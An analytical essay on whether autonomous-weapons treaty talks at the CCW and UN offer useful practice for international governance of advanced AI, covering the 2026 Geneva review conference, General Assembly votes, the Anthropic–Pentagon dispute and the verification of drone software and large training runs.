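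Aguirre also thinks it's easier to agree on autonomous weapons, which he called "the easiest possible opportunity for a 'win'" in getting military powers to cooperate. When he wrote in 2020, most AI researchers opposed an arms race in these weapons, and few if any companies were making money from the kinds that a treaty might ban. In one survey he cites, 61 percent of people opposed their use and 22 percent supported it, though campaigners against the weapons had commissioned the survey.

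A treaty would give governments institutions and methods they could reuse, and an example of rivals deciding that restraint served them all. Aguirre doubts that existing AI bodies can provide this. Groups such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, tend to leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier. The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems. Negotiators who avoid national security get no practice at handling the disputes that would matter most in a race to build advanced AI.

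One reader objected that countries in an arms race often already know they would all be better off cooperating, but each keeps arming because it can't be sure the others will stop. Aguirre agreed. A weapons treaty would therefore be good practice mainly if it gave countries some way to trust each other, which a joint statement that racing is bad would not do.

### Practice without good rules

Scharre made a weaker claim on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020. He thought it would probably help for countries to agree on some limits, "even if the specific rules don't really matter that much". The process would build "institutional muscle memory" among governments, scientists, armed forces and campaigners, and people who had worked together once would know each other the next time. He pointed out that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grew out of the groups and friendships behind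 earlier bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

This version is easier to defend, because even a weak treaty could bring people together. It's also harder to test, since almost any series of meetings does that. Much depends on who attends. The diplomats in Geneva know the laws of war well, but talks about limits on advanced AI would need people who understand chips, data centers and the leading AI companies, and governments might send officials from a different ministry. Delegations that have spent years stalling talks on weapons will also know how to use the same tactics in talks on AI.

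### Bogosian's objections

In the comments under Aguirre's essay, Bogosian asked whether anyone had learned much from the Ottawa Treaty that would help with advanced AI. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, which the Red Cross counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons, so it ought to be a close precedent. Bogosian answered, "I don't know. Maybe." Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison, and that governments had learned something from it about controlling a dangerous technology.

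Both treaties offer lessons, but not very encouraging ones. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention and then ran an enormous secret germ weapons program, which was easier to hide because the convention has no inspectors. More than 160 countries joined the Ottawa Treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they think they may need mines to defend themselves.

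Those departures fit another of Bogosian's objections. He accepted that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for military powers to agree on in 2020, but he expected agreement to get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. He suggested that governments would find it easier to coordinate on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre answered that almost nobody cared about agreements of that kind, and that the point was to show countries could agree on something important to their armed forces. His answer no longer applies to supercomputing, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and both governments now treat access to chips as a matter of national power.

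Bogosian also objected that a ban is the wrong thing to practice. He wants people to develop advanced AI safely rather than prohibit it, and he thought armies could learn a lot by trying to make autonomous weapons reliable. A complete ban would remove that opportunity.

Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon. He would prohibit slaughterbots, leave missile defenses alone and negotiate about everything in between, so armies would still get plenty of practice. This seems a good reply, because rules for advanced AI would probably also forbid a few things and attach conditions to many others, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries run reactors if they accept inspections. But Bogosian's objection still applies to anyone who thinks winning a ban is enough, because governments would learn little from banning a weapon about how to supervise a technology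 they intend to keep using.

Aguirre's argument also contains a trade-off. The more weapons resemble advanced AI in making rival powers fear falling behind, the better practice they are for governing it. But that fear also makes agreement harder. Governments could easily ban a weapon that nobody wanted, but they would learn little from it.

### What happened in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that lets its members add protocols restricting particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The newest of its five protocols dates from 2003. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. The ICRC had already called the previous Review Conference's decision on autonomous weapons a missed opportunity.

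Treaty supporters had more reason for hope in 2026. In September an expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them (JURIST 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*).

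The Seventh Review Conference opened on November 16. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

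*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that delegates spent much of the week arguing over single words. At about two o'clock on the final Saturday morning, the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and delegates had heard that its negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Countries that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving without any agreement.

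Under the final decision, government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. Members will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the experts finish. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted the outcome. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted, since either can still veto binding rules in 2028.

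The Swiss have a point, because the experts have moved from listing what an instrument might contain to drafting one. But this took more than a decade, and the hardest decision is still to come.

The consensus rule would make agreement difficult even without determined opponents. If each member independently has only a 1 percent chance of blocking a proposal, then

chance that nobody blocks it = 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28 percent.

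An agreement on advanced AI could begin with the few countries that have the most advanced chips and AI companies, above all the United States and China, rather than with 128 members. Russia's veto was decisive in Geneva, but Russia is not a leading AI developer, so its obstruction is weak evidence of whether such an agreement is possible. American opposition is more relevant, since no limit on advanced AI could work for long without the United States.

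Supporters could negotiate a weapons treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did after CCW talks produced weaker rules than they wanted. Løvold thinks they will now have to look outside the CCW. Such a treaty might well save lives, because it could make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to sell. But it would be a poor model for governing advanced AI, because the countries with the most advanced technology could stay out.

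Failure can also set a precedent. Let *s* be the chance that the weapons talks succeed, *a* the amount by which success would raise the chance of a later agreement on advanced AI, and *b* the amount by which failure would lower it. As practice, the talks are worth holding if

*s* × *a* > (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Suppose success would add ten percentage points to the chance of an AI agreement and failure would subtract two. The talks would then improve the chance of an agreement on balance if they were more than one-in-six likely to succeed. If failure did as much harm as success did good, they would need a better than even chance of success, and it would be hard to argue after November that they have one. Nobody knows the real numbers. Failure might do little harm, because governments can blame it on the CCW's rules, but it could also convince officials that talks with rivals about AI are a waste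 of time.

### The votes in New York

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes are a better guide to what most governments want, though its resolutions aren't binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
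| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completed elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations on an instrument |

Between 91 and 93 percent of the countries voting supported the text each year, so the dip in 2025 reflects fewer votes cast rather than more opposition. The requests in the text became stronger over the same period. The full Assembly votes again later, with slightly different totals. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports 166 votes in favor in 2024, up from 152 the year before. The record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows a vote of 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, in December 2025.

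Powerful countries changed sides between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 the United States voted in favor, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) notes, while India joined Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger in voting against, according to the United Nations. In October 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Washington may have turned against limits partly because drones proved useful, as Bogosian predicted. But the United States also had a new president who dislikes many international commitments, and India dropped its opposition even though it has drones too.

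These votes show that a large majority of governments can agree about military AI year after year. But they do little to support Aguirre's hope of agreement among military powers, because the countries whose cooperation matters most refuse to agree.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Keeping machines away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons ought to be one of the easiest rules for governments to accept. Most nuclear-armed states have already promised to do this, and the United States and China did so in a joint statement.

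Yet six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. It called for human control and oversight until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents. A broader resolution on military AI won much more support in the First Committee that autumn, with 166 votes in favor and 5 against, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

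Four of the governments that opposed the nuclear resolution had promised something similar themselves. They may have disliked its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or the idea of other countries setting rules for their arsenals. Whatever the reason, they seem more willing to declare their own policy than to accept an obligation.

The American and Chinese statement is probably the best diplomatic precedent for advanced AI so far, because it involves the two countries that matter most. But neither government had announced any plan to let a machine launch its missiles, so neither gave up anything it wanted, and neither agreed to inspections. A limit on training more powerful AI would require both to give up something they value.

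### Whether there is an arms race now

In March 2020, Scharre saw no arms race in autonomous weapons because, he said, "no one is building the weapons". A few, such as the Harpy, had existed for decades, but he struggled to name a program anywhere that clearly aimed to build a fully autonomous weapon.

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross said that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* also refers to an arms race. Both organizations were campaigning for a treaty, so they had a reason to make the situation sound urgent. Governments were more cautious a year earlier, warning in a resolution only of the "risk of an emerging arms race", quoted in Stop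 Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Even so, Scharre's description is out of date. Russia has launched drones that can select a final target without an operator, Ukraine has said it is testing its own, and the Pentagon has set up a command for autonomous warfare.

Scharre defined an arms race as spending above the normal pace of modernization. Spending on autonomy is hard to measure, because autonomy is often a few hundred dollars' worth of electronics and some software inside an ordinary drone. Russia and Ukraine are clearly competing, but countries at war always do. There is less evidence of a race between the United States and China, though in January the Pentagon gave instructions to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", as we would expect from a government that believes it is in a race.

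These changes make autonomous weapons more like advanced AI than they were in 2020, so making rules for them is, in principle, better practice for governing advanced AI. But the changes also remove much of what made the weapons seem an easy place to start, because companies now earn money from the technology and governments at war depend on parts of it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can set limits too. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether an AI developer can keep a limit that its own government opposes.

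The Pentagon could already get Anthropic's models through Palantir when it gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Pentagon ruled out models with restrictions on lawful military use. It refused Anthropic's request for assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a public statement in February. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defense, but argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and he offered to help improve them. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law hasn't caught up with this.

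The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either of these things, but that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a tool within the law. Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for military decisions. An army also has practical reasons to worry about a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation.

At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously used mostly against firms with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI said its agreement protected similar limits, although it allowed all lawful uses.

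Anthropic sued, and the case split in two because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

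Anthropic never agreed to drop its limit, but the limit applied only to Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon could buy from another company. Much the same happened in 2018, when Google left Project Maven and Palantir took over. A developer's refusal can delay a government and draw public attention to an issue, but it can't stop a government that has other suppliers. If several leading companies had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had a harder choice, though agreeing to do so might have broken competition law.

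The appeals court's reasoning matters beyond this case. A developer that can change, restrict or withdraw a model after selling it can also correct the model if it turns out to be misaligned. For an army, the same ability lets an outsider interfere with its equipment. Both concerns are reasonable, and an army could address them by taking responsibility for correcting the model itself, but it would need staff who understood the model about as well as its makers did.

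The dispute is also evidence that the US government can put heavy pressure on an AI company. In this case it was trying to remove a limit, but it could use its purchasing power in much the same way to impose one on a developer that was training dangerous models carelessly. American rules for advanced AI may therefore depend mainly on whether the government wants them, and less on whether companies would obey.

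### What inspectors could check

Countries that fear cheating want a way to detect it, but this is very hard for autonomous weapons because the forbidden part may be only a few lines of software.

Suppose a treaty required a person to choose every target, and inspectors visited a warehouse of attack drones. If 1 percent of the drones contained forbidden software, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The bigger difficulties would be that the army could load different software the day after the inspectors left, and that it would be reluctant to show them any code, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognizes tanks could work out how to hide them.

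Inspectors could instead look for evidence after an attack. A treaty might require weapons to keep tamper-resistant records of who chose each target, which an accused country could show to investigators. At Zaporizhzhia, experts learned what the Russian drones could do because some failed to explode and their computers weren't encrypted, but a country that wanted to cheat would encrypt its drones' computers.

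Large training runs are easier to find because they need so much equipment:

chips needed = total calculations ÷ (calculations per chip per second × seconds available).

A high-end chip from 2023 can realistically manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so finishing a run of 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days would take about 32,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. A secret laboratory with only 1,000 of these chips would need nearly eight years for the same run.

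Satellites can photograph a data center that size, and electricity companies know about it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could count chips as they leave the factory and ask where they went. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's records to check that the developer had followed the rules, ideally without learning its secrets. Nobody has tried this between rival countries.

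The advantage may not last. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, the same training run would need about 1,000 chips after five years. Developers could also divide a run among several smaller data centers. Inspectors who watch for training runs may also miss what happens after a model is trained, because running a few copies takes far less equipment and an army could turn a general model into a cyber agent with little additional training. Checking what people do with a finished model is about as hard as checking the software in a drone.

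Negotiators who concentrate on weapons software would therefore be practicing one of the hardest kinds of verification, and not the kind that would help most with large training runs. This limits what governments could learn from a weapons treaty, but it also makes failure in Geneva weak evidence that they couldn't verify limits on training. Governments could test that more directly, without waiting for all 128 members of the CCW. The United States and China could each let inspectors count the chips in one civilian data center and check the records of one training run that had no military value. If the inspectors missed a violation that the hosts had planted, both countries would learn of the weakness before relying on the method.
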